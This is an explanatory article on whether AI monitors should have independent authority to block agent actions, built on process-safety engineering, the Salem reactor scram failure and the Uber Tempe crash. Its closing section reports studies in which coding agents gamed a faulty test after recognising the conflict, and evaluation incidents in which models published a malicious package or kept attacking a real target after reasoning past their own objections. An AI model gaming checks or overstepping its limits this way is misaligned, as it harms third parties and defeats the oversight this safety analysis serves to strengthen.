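# Giving AI self-monitors independent authority to halt actions they flag as unsafe

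## What counts as a protection layer, and how its value is calculated

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Agents make mistakes, and outsiders can trick them, so many developers pair an agent with a monitor, which is anything that examines an AI system's behaviour and judges whether it is unsafe. Some monitors can block an action they flag as unsafe. Others only log it, alert a member of staff or return their verdict to the agent, and the action goes ahead unless something else intervenes.

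These systems differ in authority to halt, the power to stop an action without the consent of the watched system or of a person. Engineers who design refineries and chemical plants have faced the same issue for decades. They credit a safeguard with reducing risk only if it can detect a hazard, decide what to do and act in time, and would still work after the failure it guards against. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and judged the application of system safety and reliability engineering to the most capable general-purpose AI models "comparatively limited".

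### Agents and their monitors

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its task and the results so far, then proposes a step, such as a command to delete a folder. Ordinary software executes the step and feeds the result back to the model. A safeguard can act after the model proposes a step and before the software executes it. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), which describes a method for turning governance rules into checks on running agents, argues that agents are harder to guard than chatbots because their decisions unfold over many tool calls rather than in a single answer.

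*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes two monitor designs. In "neural" guardrails, a second language model or a trained classifier judges what the agent is doing. In "symbolic" guardrails, a program applies explicit rules. Given a rule against delete commands on a customer database, a symbolic guardrail will refuse every one. A neural guardrail can also judge cases for which nobody wrote a rule, but its verdicts are probabilistic, so it cannot guarantee that it will stop a given unsafe action.

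A self-monitor is a monitor that belongs to the AI system it watches. The kind closest to the system is self-critique, in which a model reviews its own plan, action or answer. A developer can add self-critique with a few lines of instruction and no second model. The review has access to all the information the agent had when it made the plan, but it is also exposed to whatever misled the agent.

A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories, here safe and unsafe. A blocking classifier is one whose verdict can prevent the proposed action or output. The same classifier connected only to a log detects just as many unsafe actions without preventing any, so "blocking" describes how the classifier is connected rather than how good it is.

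### Why a plant keeps control and shutdown apart

Ed Marszal of the safety consultancy Kenexis, who serves on a committee that develops the relevant standards, explains the engineering using the example of a fired heater, a common piece of refinery equipment. Burners heat a firebox, and a liquid flowing through metal tubes inside it carries the heat away. If the flow drops, the tubes overheat and can eventually melt and burst open in the flames.

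Two systems can respond. The ordinary control system, which runs the heater all day, can turn the burners down to a minimum flame so the heater is ready to resume when the flow recovers. The shutdown system cuts off the fuel gas, which puts the fire out. Operators have good reason to prefer the minimum flame, because restarting means purging the firebox and relighting it in sequence, and the product may go off specification in the meantime. They still install the shutdown system because some heater tubes carry hydrogen and hydrogen sulphide at very high pressure, and a burst could kill people.

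IEC 61511 is the international standard for shutdown systems in the process industries, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reproduces its 2003 edition unchanged. Under the standard, a shutdown system consists of sensors, logic solvers and final elements. In the heater, a sensor measures the flow, a logic solver compares the reading with a limit, and the final element is the valve that closes the fuel line. Without the valve, the system could detect an unsafe flow but could not cut off the fuel.

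The standard requires enough separation between the control system and the shutdown system that the control system cannot compromise the shutdown, unless a company builds both to the same demanding rules. The two systems also may not share a device whose failure would upset the process and require a shutdown, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. For example, if one flow meter feeds both of the heater's systems and sticks at a normal reading, the control system lets the real flow fall and the shutdown system leaves the fuel on, so a single fault both causes the emergency and disables the protection against it.

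Maintenance is another reason, because staff often adjust control systems to suit new products or schedules. Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group wrote *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* in 2009, after petrol overflowed a tank at the Buncefield depot and the vapour exploded. The group pointed out that minor changes to control hardware and software may get less rigorous review than changes to a shutdown system. Routine work can therefore weaken a safeguard inside the control system.

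Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes two forms of protective action that carry over well to software. A trip detects that the plant has passed a set point and brings it to a safe state. An interlock prevents an operator or the control system from taking an action that might start a hazard. A monitor that shuts down an agent's session mid-task resembles a trip, while one that holds each command until it passes inspection resembles an interlock.

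In this comparison, the agent corresponds to the control system because it does the work and its errors create the emergencies. Engineers who put language models into plants have also kept the model separate from the protection layers. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the model "never holds execution authority". A validator checks each proposal, and an engineered fallback takes over if the validator rejects it. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) goes further and lets a reasoning model make run-time decisions for a simulated plant, through a narrow interface that a program verifies. The paper classes that verification as an independent protection layer. The verification limits what a wrong decision can affect, but the design also keeps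 the plant's shutdown system in place above the model, so safety never depends on the verification alone. The evaluation covers only one process. Most software agents have no equivalent of that shutdown system, so their monitor is often the only thing that can stop a bad command from taking effect.

### The definition and its seven attributes

The glossary of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety gives the usual definition of an independent protection layer: a device, system or action that can prevent a scenario from reaching its undesired consequence and is not impaired by the initiating event or any other layer in the scenario. The initiating event is the failure or error that starts the sequence. For an agent, it might be a misread instruction that leads the model to propose deleting the wrong database.

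The definition turns on preventing. Detection does not appear in it, although preventing something usually requires detecting it first.

A layer must also have seven core attributes. The table's middle column explains them, following *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note for practitioners by the consultancy Primatech. The right-hand column adapts the attributes to AI monitors and is not recognized in process safety.

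| Attribute | In a plant | For an AI monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The layer works regardless of what caused the emergency and of whether other layers have failed | Whatever misled the agent leaves the monitor's judgement and its power to stop intact |
| Functionality | It responds effectively, within the time required, in every operating mode where the hazard can arise | It covers every tool the agent can use and stops an action before the action takes effect |
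| Integrity | It reduces the risk by a specified amount | It stops a known share of unsafe actions, and evidence supports the figure |
| Reliability | It performs to specification for a stated period under all relevant conditions | It keeps working through long sessions, heavy traffic and service outages |
| Validation, maintenance and audit | Staff test it periodically and keep it in repair | Staff regularly send known unsafe actions through the live system and confirm that it blocks them |
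| Access security | Physical and administrative controls prevent unauthorised changes | Neither the agent nor an ordinary user can switch it off or edit its rules |
| Management of change | Someone reviews, documents and approves each modification beforehand | Someone retests it before a new model, prompt or tool goes live |

Primatech points out that the same safeguard may count as a protection layer in one scenario but not in another. A monitor that inspects every shell command can be a layer against the deletion of a database, but not against a leak of confidential text through an email tool that the monitor does not cover. Knowing that a product "has a monitor" therefore tells us little unless we also know which harm is in question and how it could happen.

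If an operator's error starts the emergency, Primatech gives no credit to a safeguard that needs the same operator to act, because it isn't independent. The fuel-storage guidance applies this rule to aids that operators set up for themselves, such as a personal alarm that sounds when a tank is nearly full. These aids are useful, but they typically rely on the person whose job is to stop the transfer, so the guidance counts them towards the operator's reliability rather than as a protection layer.

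Self-critique fits that description closely. A model that reviews its own commands may well propose fewer destructive ones, and on this reasoning an analyst should record that benefit as a lower frequency of initiating events. Listing self-critique as a separate protection layer as well would count the same benefit twice.

### Multiplying the layers

Engineers estimate how much protection layers reduce risk with a method called layer of protection analysis. AIChE traces it to the 1990s, when operating companies developed it as a simplified form of risk assessment with conservative rules and order-of-magnitude estimates. The analyst picks one accident scenario, estimates how often its initiating event occurs, identifies the independent layers, and estimates how likely each is to fail when needed. Multiplying these estimates gives the expected frequency of the accident, which the analyst compares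 with the frequency the company can tolerate. If the result is too high, the plant needs another layer or a better one.

Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, gives the simplest form of the calculation:

frequency of harm = frequency of initiating event × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is one layer's probability of failure on demand, the chance that the layer fails when it is needed. The risk reduction factor is one divided by p. A layer that fails one time in ten has a factor of 10, so it cuts the frequency of harm to a tenth.

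Suppose an agent attempts 12 destructive deletions a year, and an AI monitor that can block them fails to stop 10%. When a deletion goes through, the company restores the data from backups, but the restoration fails 5% of the time. The formula then gives 12 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.06 permanent data losses a year, or about one every 17 years.

Suppose the company reconfigures the monitor so that it only logs. It detects attempted deletions as well as before, but they all go ahead, so its probability of failure on demand is 1. The company can then expect 12 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.6 losses a year, or one every 20 months, the same as with no monitor. Staff who read the log may still correct the agent and cut next year's attempts from 12 to 6, but this reduces the first term of the formula and happens after the first losses.

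The backups need the same scrutiny as the monitor. If the agent's credentials also allow it to delete the backups, one bad command can destroy both copies, and the 5% must be raised to nearly 100%. The company would then lose data 1.2 times a year with the blocking monitor and 12 times a year with the logging one. Jahanian stresses that the multiplication is valid only when layers are independent of each other and of the initiating event. When they aren't, analysts use fault trees, which map how one failure leads to another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for stacked legal checks on the actions of AI systems, sets the same condition for its own safeguards. In AI systems, the common violation is two monitors with a shared blind spot, and multiplying their failure probabilities can badly underestimate the chance that both fail.

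A plant engineer would object to the 12 attempts, because HSE uses probability of failure on demand for systems that have to act no more than about once a year, and gives busier systems a failure rate per hour. The reason is that broken hardware, such as a seized valve, stays broken until someone tests it or needs it. If the plant needs the valve every month, there cannot be more accidents than seizures, so multiplying the probability of failure by the number of demands may overstate the danger. A classifier, by contrast, may pass one bad command and then block a different one, so a probability per attempt describes it reasonably well as long as the attempts differ from one another. If the agent keeps repeating a command that the classifier misses, the command may get through every time, and the average does not predict how often the classifier will fail.

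The fuller version of the formula in the fuel-storage guidance adds up all the initiating events that can lead to the same harm and includes terms for enabling conditions, which are circumstances that must hold for an initiating event to matter. A tank can overflow only while someone is filling it, and an agent can delete a database only while it has permission to do so. If the agent in the example had that permission in one session out of four, and its attempts were spread evenly over sessions, the losses would fall from 0.06 to 0.015 a year with no change to the monitor. This supports the warning in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* that run-time filtering usually cannot make an agent safe if its access to tools is too broad. But permissions tend to grow, and the guidance advises caution about taking credit for enabling conditions because they can change during normal operations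 without anyone noticing that the risk calculation depended on them.

### Detect, decide, stop

The 10% failure rate in the example applies to the monitor as a whole, but a protection layer has internal stages. Under the fuel-storage guidance, a layer must at least be able to detect the hazardous condition, determine what to do, and take "effective and timely action" that brings the condition under control. If any of these abilities is missing, the guidance calls the layer incomplete or partial and treats it as an enhancement to another layer.

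Its example is an alarm for a high liquid level in a tank. The alarm has its own instrument, separate from the one operators use to control the filling, so it meets the test of independence. To be a complete layer, it also needs someone or something to determine the response and a way to carry it out, such as an independent valve or pump shut-off. If a person has to hear the alarm and respond, that person becomes part of the layer, as do any delays and distractions that affect their response.

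Since all the stages must succeed, their probabilities multiply:

probability of success = detection × decision × stop in time

Each factor is conditional on the previous stage succeeding. Suppose a second hypothetical monitor detects 95% of unsafe actions. When it detects one, it decides to stop the action 90% of the time; in the other cases its score falls below the threshold for intervening, or the software treats the finding as only a warning. When it decides to stop an action, it does so in time in 90% of cases. The layer therefore succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.77 and fails 23% of the time, which gives a risk reduction factor of a little over 4. If this monitor replaced the one in the earlier example that fails 10% of the time, there would be about 0.14 permanent losses a year, more than twice as many.

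A buyer who looked only at the detection rate would expect a risk reduction factor of 20. Improving the detector doesn't help much, because the layer still fails 19% of the time even with perfect detection. If the developer leaves detection at 95% and makes the stop perfectly reliable, the failure rate drops to about 14%. To reach a risk reduction factor of 10, each of the three stages would have to succeed about 96.5% of the time. For a factor of 100, each could fail only about once in 300 attempts.

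When the monitor cannot stop anything, the last factor is zero, and so is the product. The layer fails on every demand, and its risk reduction factor is 1. A monitor that detects 99.9% of unsafe actions then provides no more protection than one that detects none, unless someone else acts on what it finds.

Timing is a property of the stop rather than the detector, and it depends on the available time, which is the period between the first detectable sign of a hazard and the last point at which someone can still prevent the harm. Marszal notes that after a complete loss of flow in the fired heater, the tubes can take many minutes, hours or even days to fail, and some companies delay the full shutdown to give the minimum flame a chance to work. An agent's delete command can finish within seconds. If a monitor reviews the record only after the command has finished, no available time remains,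 however quickly the monitor works.

A monitor that inspects each command before execution avoids this difficulty, because no command runs until the monitor approves it. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* cites research by Huang and colleagues indicating that intervening before execution is often safer than filtering afterwards, since some harms are irreversible. Inspection delays every command, including the harmless ones.

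### Integrity bands and the limit on credit

IEC 61511 grades shutdown functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. In the 2003 text from the Bureau of Indian Standards, the lowest level, SIL 1, covers functions that fail on 1% to 10% of demands, a risk reduction factor above 10 and up to 100. Each higher level multiplies that factor by ten, up to SIL 4, where it runs from 10,000 to 100,000. Under the standard, companies should avoid needing SIL 4 where they reasonably can. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a critique of the risk thresholds that AI developers set for themselves, gives the same failure range for SIL 1.

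A control system that does not meet the standard gets less credit than any of these. If a company wants to count it as a protection layer, as with the minimum flame on the heater, the 2003 edition requires the risk reduction factor to be "below 10". According to Kenexis, clause 9.3.2 of the current standard allows a factor "less than or equal to 10". In practice, both versions set the maximum where the lowest integrity level begins. A company that claims this maximum still has to document and test the function.

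The ceiling also applies outside control systems. Under the fuel-storage guidance, any instrumented protection that does not comply with the standard can be credited with a factor of at most 10, even if it was installed purely for safety.

No regulator applies IEC 61511 to an AI monitor that guards a database, so the comparison is an analogy, but it is still useful for checking marketing claims. The first invented monitor fails 10% of the time, which is the lowest failure rate a plant can claim for equipment not built to the standard. A vendor who advertises a monitor that stops 99% of unsafe actions is claiming a risk reduction factor of 100, the top of SIL 1. A plant that made this claim would have to show how it designed the function, how it tests it and how it controls changes to it.

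Clause 9.3.4 also limits how many items in one scenario may run through the control system. Marszal explains that pure independence would allow only one, but the standards committee thought that too restrictive and allowed two. The heater scenario can easily have three: a failed control loop that causes the low flow, an alarm on the same system that warns the operator, and the minimum-flame function. In that case, one of them can't receive credit. An agent platform can also reach three if a single vendor's software hosts the agent, its self-critique and the service that sends alerts.

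Good test results might justify crediting an AI monitor with more than a factor of 10, and the case for this is stronger than the analogy with refineries suggests. Nobody can trigger a refinery's emergency shutdown thousands of times to see how often it works, but a developer can send thousands of unsafe actions to a classifier in an afternoon. If a monitor blocks 29 test attacks without a miss, that supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that it fails less than one time in ten. Blocking about 300 in a row would support a failure rate below one in a hundred.

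Those numbers hold only if the tests resemble the real demands. The standard distinguishes random hardware failures, which come from wear and occur at a rate engineers can predict across many similar parts, from systematic failures, which come from flaws in design or software. According to the standard, systematic failures are hard to predict statistically because the events that lead to them are hard to foresee. A classifier's misses are mostly systematic. It misses certain kinds of input, so its miss rate in service depends on how often those inputs arrive, which an attacker can influence. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that, because systematic failures are hard to predict, software engineers reach an integrity level by applying more rigorous development techniques as the target level rises, rather than by measuring random failures.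 It is far from clear what the equivalent techniques would be for a neural network that learned its judgements from data.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests that standards equivalent to SILs could help frontier AI developers explain their safety process, though it acknowledges that safety engineers have long had reservations about SILs. It describes the levels that AI companies already use, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, as a potential analogue. The resemblance is limited, because those levels identify model capabilities that call for safeguards, whereas a SIL specifies how often a particular safeguard may fail when needed. A company can therefore assign its model to a high safety level without knowing how often its monitor would stop a destructive command.

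## Reactors and cars that detected danger and did not stop

In 1983 the protection system of a nuclear reactor at Salem, New Jersey, sent a valid shutdown signal twice in three days, but a mechanism had worn out, and both times the reactor kept running until an operator stepped in. In 2018 the software of a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, calculated that the car was about to hit a pedestrian, but the car did not brake hard because engineers had deliberately limited the software's ability to brake.

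### Two breakers at Salem

Dropping control rods into a reactor's core stops the chain reaction because the rods absorb neutrons. Engineers call this a trip or scram. At Salem Unit 1, the power that held the rods up passed through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one would drop them. When a sensor reading crossed its limit, the protection system signalled both breakers to open.

At 12:21 a.m. on February 25, 1983, as the Salem nuclear plant was starting up after refuelling, the water in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system signalled the reactor to shut down, but both trip breakers stayed closed. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*. *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event*, from What is Nuclear, puts the delay at 25 seconds and the reactor's power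 at 12%. The low power helped prevent damage to the plant. Until that week, no US commercial reactor had failed to shut down automatically on a valid signal, according to the NRC conference paper *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem* (1983).

The manual trip worked because each breaker had two devices that could open it. When the protection system removes voltage from the undervoltage attachment, a latch releases and a lever lifts the breaker's trip bar. The shunt attachment opens the breaker when it receives voltage. The automatic signal went only to the undervoltage attachment, while the manual switch operated both, and the shunt attachment shut the reactor down. The NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) explains that the plant's safety analysis did not rely on the shunt attachment, and that regulations did not require it to be safety grade.

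The two breakers failed together because they had the same design and had both been neglected. NRC investigators found binding and friction in the undervoltage attachments. They listed dirt, poor lubrication, corrosion and wear as causes that probably acted together, and considered wear from frequent use the most likely. In one attachment, a rough latch had worn a groove into its spring, and the friction reduced the force available to lift the trip bar. Westinghouse, the manufacturer, rejected any new breaker whose bar took more than 31 ounces of force to lift. One of the six Salem breakers that investigators measured needed 38 ounces.

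Salem had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them. In January 1983, after a breaker failed to open at the neighbouring Unit 2, staff cleaned and lubricated the attachments on Unit 1 but did not follow the manufacturer's latest recommendations. The work orders classed the job as unrelated to safety, so quality assurance staff never reviewed it. The NRC thought improper lubrication during this job might have caused some of the corrosion.

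Salem's two breakers failed together twice in three days, which would be very unlikely if their failures were independent. Suppose each breaker fails to open once in 100 demands. Independent failures would then coincide once in 10,000 demands. The NRC staff estimated that reactors of the period needed their protection systems about ten times a year, so a plant could expect one double failure in a thousand years.

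Regular tests had not revealed the problem. Staff opened the breakers with the shunt attachment every week, but tested each breaker through the undervoltage attachment only once every two months. Most tests therefore did not check the attachment that the automatic signal relied on. Both breakers also opened correctly during real trips on February 20, two days before the first failure, so even success under real conditions was weak evidence that they would open the next time.

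### The failure that looked like a success

The earlier failure, on February 22, went unnoticed for four days because the reactor had shut down as everyone expected. A fault in the plant's electrical supply had set off many alarms and disabled some equipment and indicators. After 20 to 30 seconds the shift supervisor ordered a manual trip. The operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back before turning it. Plant conditions happened to reach the automatic trip limit at nearly the same moment, so the manual trip hid the failure of the automatic one.

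Salem had no formal procedure for reviewing a trip before restarting. Staff restarted the reactor on February 25 with the same breakers, which failed again. They did not re-examine the computer's printout of the first event until February 26, in response to the NRC's questions. They then found that the breakers had failed to respond to a valid signal in that event too.

The operators on duty on February 25 also took about half an hour to recognise that the protection system had failed. The control room displayed the trip signal, but in the NRC's words the operators "neither understood nor trusted the indications", and they tripped the reactor because of their own reading of the plant's condition. Their distrust had some basis, since later tests showed that a signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could set off the alarm without lasting long enough to open the breakers.

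Thirty seconds was fast enough at Salem. In the most demanding event of this kind that the NRC analysed, a complete loss of feedwater, pressure stayed within design limits if operators tripped the turbine within about 90 seconds. The manual trip worked as an unplanned safeguard because the operators had time to act and their switch activated a mechanism that the worn latches could not block.

### What the regulator demanded

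The quickest fix was to connect the automatic signal to the device that had worked. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, the agency required this in July 1983 for reactors made by Westinghouse and by Babcock & Wilcox, and told all plants to test their different trip mechanisms independently. This corrected the weakness found at Salem, but both attachments still act on the same breaker, so a fault in the breaker itself could make both ineffective.

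NRC staff wanted further changes, which they set out in a paper for the commissioners that Minogue (1983) forwarded in *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS)*. The paper dealt with reactors that fail to scram after an anticipated transient, which is a disturbance that engineers expect during a plant's life, such as a loss of feedwater. The staff accepted that existing protection systems might cope with several random, independent failures, but cited Salem as evidence that one cause could defeat a whole system. They proposed that Westinghouse reactors, like those of two other manufacturers, should have a second scram system of a different design, including different breakers. They estimated that their package of rules would cost between $3.5 million and $5.5 million per plant.

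The rule now in force does not require a second scram system in Westinghouse reactors like Salem's, the type that prompted the concern. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, reactors made by Combustion Engineering and by Babcock & Wilcox must have "a diverse scram system" that reaches from the sensor output to "interruption of power to the control rods". Westinghouse reactors must have equipment "diverse from the reactor trip system" that automatically starts the auxiliary feedwater and trips the turbine. This equipment limits the damage from a failed scram but does not insert the rods.

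The rule requires the backup equipment to be "independent (from sensor output to the final actuation device)" of the existing trip system. Because the requirement starts at the sensor's output, the two systems could read the same sensors, but a second computer that sent its commands to the same final device would not qualify.

### The car that was not allowed to brake hard

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself through Tempe at about 44 mph. It hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was going 39 mph when it hit her. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in emergencies, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

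The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table gives the main steps.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects her; the software places her outside the car's path |
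| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between unknown object and vehicle | The software treats her as stationary or as moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | The software again treats her as stationary, then as moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | She is partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | She is fully in the car's path and steering can no longer avoid her; the software holds back braking for one second |
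| 0.2 | Bicycle | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator takes the wheel |

Of the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact, 4.4 passed before the software identified an emergency, so the question of its authority to stop the car arose only in the last 1.2 seconds. Whenever the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her movement and could not use it to predict that she was crossing. Uber had also not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks.

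According to the preliminary findings, which Engadget reported in *NTSB's preliminary report on Uber crash focuses on emergency braking* (2018), the system recognized the danger 1.3 seconds before impact. Uber said that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control and that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report changes the time to 1.2 seconds and shows that the software could brake in an emergency, within limits, and that it gave an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact.

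Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, or a sharper onset of braking than the software was allowed to use. The software then held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second but got no alert when it began. If permitted braking could then still prevent the collision, the software applied it. Otherwise it sounded the alert and slowed the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it had the least authority when a collision was most certain.

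Uber held back the car's response briefly because it feared that the software might mistake a harmless object for a hazard and make a violent, unnecessary manoeuvre. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could be reasonable in a system still under development. It objected that Uber also barred the car from braking to soften a crash and relied on a single operator as the backup. Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car about five months before the crash. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

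After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and let the software brake to reduce the severity of a collision. Uber reported no increase in false alarms that led to hard braking. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Uber was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, whereas it had previously tested at up to 45 mph. It does not show how often the original software would have braked unnecessarily at the speeds that worried its designers.

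Permission to brake would also have achieved little unless the software could brake hard enough. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. If the software had started braking then, increasing the deceleration at its permitted rate of 5 metres per second cubed, the car would still have been travelling at about 35 mph on impact. At the rate of 20 that Uber later adopted, it would have been travelling at about 23 mph. These rough calculations ignore the extra time the woman would have had to get clear, but they show that the stopping mechanism needs as much attention as the permission to use it.

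### A warning compared with a brake

The Volvo came with a collision system that could warn the driver and brake automatically, but Uber's installation switched it off whenever the self-driving software was active. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber solved both problems by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which system should take priority.

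Volvo later simulated how the factory system would have responded, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic braking would have started 1.4 seconds before. Without any driver reaction, braking avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations, because the slower car gave the pedestrian time to pass. In the other three, the impact speed fell below 10 mph.

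The effectiveness of a warning alone would have depended on how fast the driver reacted. The gap between the warning and the automatic braking was 1.1 seconds, so a driver who took longer than that to brake fully would have braked later than the automatic system. According to the NTSB's analysis, a driver had to apply full braking about two seconds before impact to stop short of the pedestrian, which left half a second after the warning. A driver looking down at a phone would probably have braked too late to stop, though even a late response could have slowed the car or let the pedestrian get clear.

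The result of 17 out of 20 warrants caution. Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the woman walked in a straight line at constant speed. The three remaining impacts are also hard to reconcile with Volvo's specification, which capped the speed reduction at 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. From about 43 mph, either limit would leave the car moving at more than 10 mph.

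Physical tests support the general result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In tests by the European New Car Assessment Programme, a related Volvo with the same generation of equipment avoided an adult crossing its path at speeds of up to 37 mph, somewhat slower than the car in Tempe. These tests do not measure how many crashes automatic braking prevents in ordinary traffic, where drivers are usually more attentive and hazards vary. For this hazard, though, automatic braking prevented the collision or reduced its speed even when the driver did nothing, whereas a warning would have needed the driver to respond.

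### What carries over to AI

A developer who wants a monitor to stop an agent can learn from Salem to run tests through the live system, because a team that tests only the classifier may never learn that its verdicts don't stop the agent. Salem's staff made a similar mistake when they tested the wrong attachment every week. The developer can also record, whenever a person steps in, whether the automatic stop worked. If a user sees an agent deleting files and closes the session in time, the monitor's failure may never be noticed.

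The American rule also suggests checking whether the stop has its own path. If the monitor can end the session only through the agent's own software, a fault in that software can leave the agent running. Revoking the agent's password at the database uses a different final element, and it works even if the agent's process keeps running.

The Tempe car is closer to the monitors that companies connect only to a log or an alert. Uber's engineers reasonably worried that false stops could cause harm, so they relied on a person to handle emergencies. But the software did not alert that person until 0.2 seconds before the impact. A company that keeps its monitor from blocking actions for the same reason needs to show that someone will receive the alert while they can still act on it.

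An AI monitor can fail in different ways from a breaker, which does not reinterpret its instructions. The signal at Salem was unambiguous, and engineers could look for the fault with a force gauge. The NRC investigators thought a new attachment would probably have worked properly, because all the causes they suspected develop with age. A new copy of a classifier, however, misses the same inputs as the old one. If the monitor is a language model, the text it reads can also change its verdict, and the writer of that text may have intended this. Ordinary software already presents part of this problem. The IAEA's *Criteria for diverse actuation systems for nuclear power plants* (2018) singles out programmable digital protection systems in its discussion of common-cause failure.

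Braking also helps even when it is late or partial, because a slower car does less damage, and engineers can measure the benefit in miles per hour. For many of an agent's actions, the benefit of a partial stop can't be measured this way. Stopping an agent after it has sent an email does not bring the email back, and halting a database update midway can leave the records in a worse state than either finishing it or never starting.

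The Tempe software, however, had to interpret what it saw before it could brake, and in this respect it most resembles an AI monitor. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than four seconds before impact, early enough to avoid her. Uber ran the simulation itself, but the result suggests that better interpretation would have gained far more time than removing the one-second delay. A monitor for an AI agent has a harder task, because the same delete command may be routine cleaning or a disaster, depending on what the user asked for and what the folder contains.

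## Self-critique and self-reporting by the same model

The agent that proposes a delete command has usually already read the user's request and looked inside the folder. This makes it an obvious candidate for judging whether the command is safe, which is its task in self-critique.

The model first drafts an action, such as a command to delete files. The developer's instructions tell it to review the draft, for example by checking whether the user asked for the deletion and whether anyone could undo it. The model writes an assessment, then chooses whether to revise the command, refuse to continue, report the problem or proceed. The same network writes the draft, the assessment and the choice, working from the same instructions and session record each time. If the model believed a misleading note in the folder that described the files as disposable copies, that note is still there when it reviews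 the command. If training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, that reward also influenced how it weighs objections. The model's flags on its own actions are only advisory, so it can still take an action it has flagged.

The effect of a flag depends on the surrounding software. In the simplest design, the software does nothing with the flag, and the model decides whether to proceed. A developer can also have the software report flags to a person or another monitor while the model keeps control of the action. In the strictest design, a program outside the model blocks any command the model has flagged as unsafe. The model then cannot overrule its own flag, although it still decides what to flag.

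### Recognising a problem and going ahead

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested what coding agents do when they cannot succeed honestly. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. One task asked for a palindrome checker that ignores case and punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The instructions told agents to follow the specification, not to edit the tests, and that their work would be accepted only if it passed all five. Seven models attempted each task six times, under varying pressure.

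Five of the models cheated, in 467 of their 600 episodes, mostly by rewriting the solution to fit the bad test. Two language-model judges read the agents' reasoning and agreed that the agent had recognised the conflict in 454 of those episodes (97%). In about a third, the agent called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating.

The five models did not cheat in 133 episodes, so they held back in at most 133 of the 587 cases where they recognised the conflict, or 23%. In terms of the stages of a protection layer, they nearly always detected the problem but decided to stop less than a quarter of the time.

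The other two models came from Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Neither cheated in any of their 240 episodes, and they reported the faulty test in all but two. The same arrangement can therefore work almost perfectly or hardly at all, depending on the model. Asking a model in advance what it would do is a poor way to predict its behavior. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, then cheated in 103 of 120 coding episodes.

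Some of the cheating probably came from instructions that left unclear whether the user cared more about the specification or the tests. When Ozer and Nti added guidance that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further episodes. The change was small, but someone had to foresee the conflict and write the rule.

Models have also argued themselves out of their own objections while acting on real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into fictional targets. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, planned to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It reasoned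 that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. It published the package, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company but did not stop in any of them.

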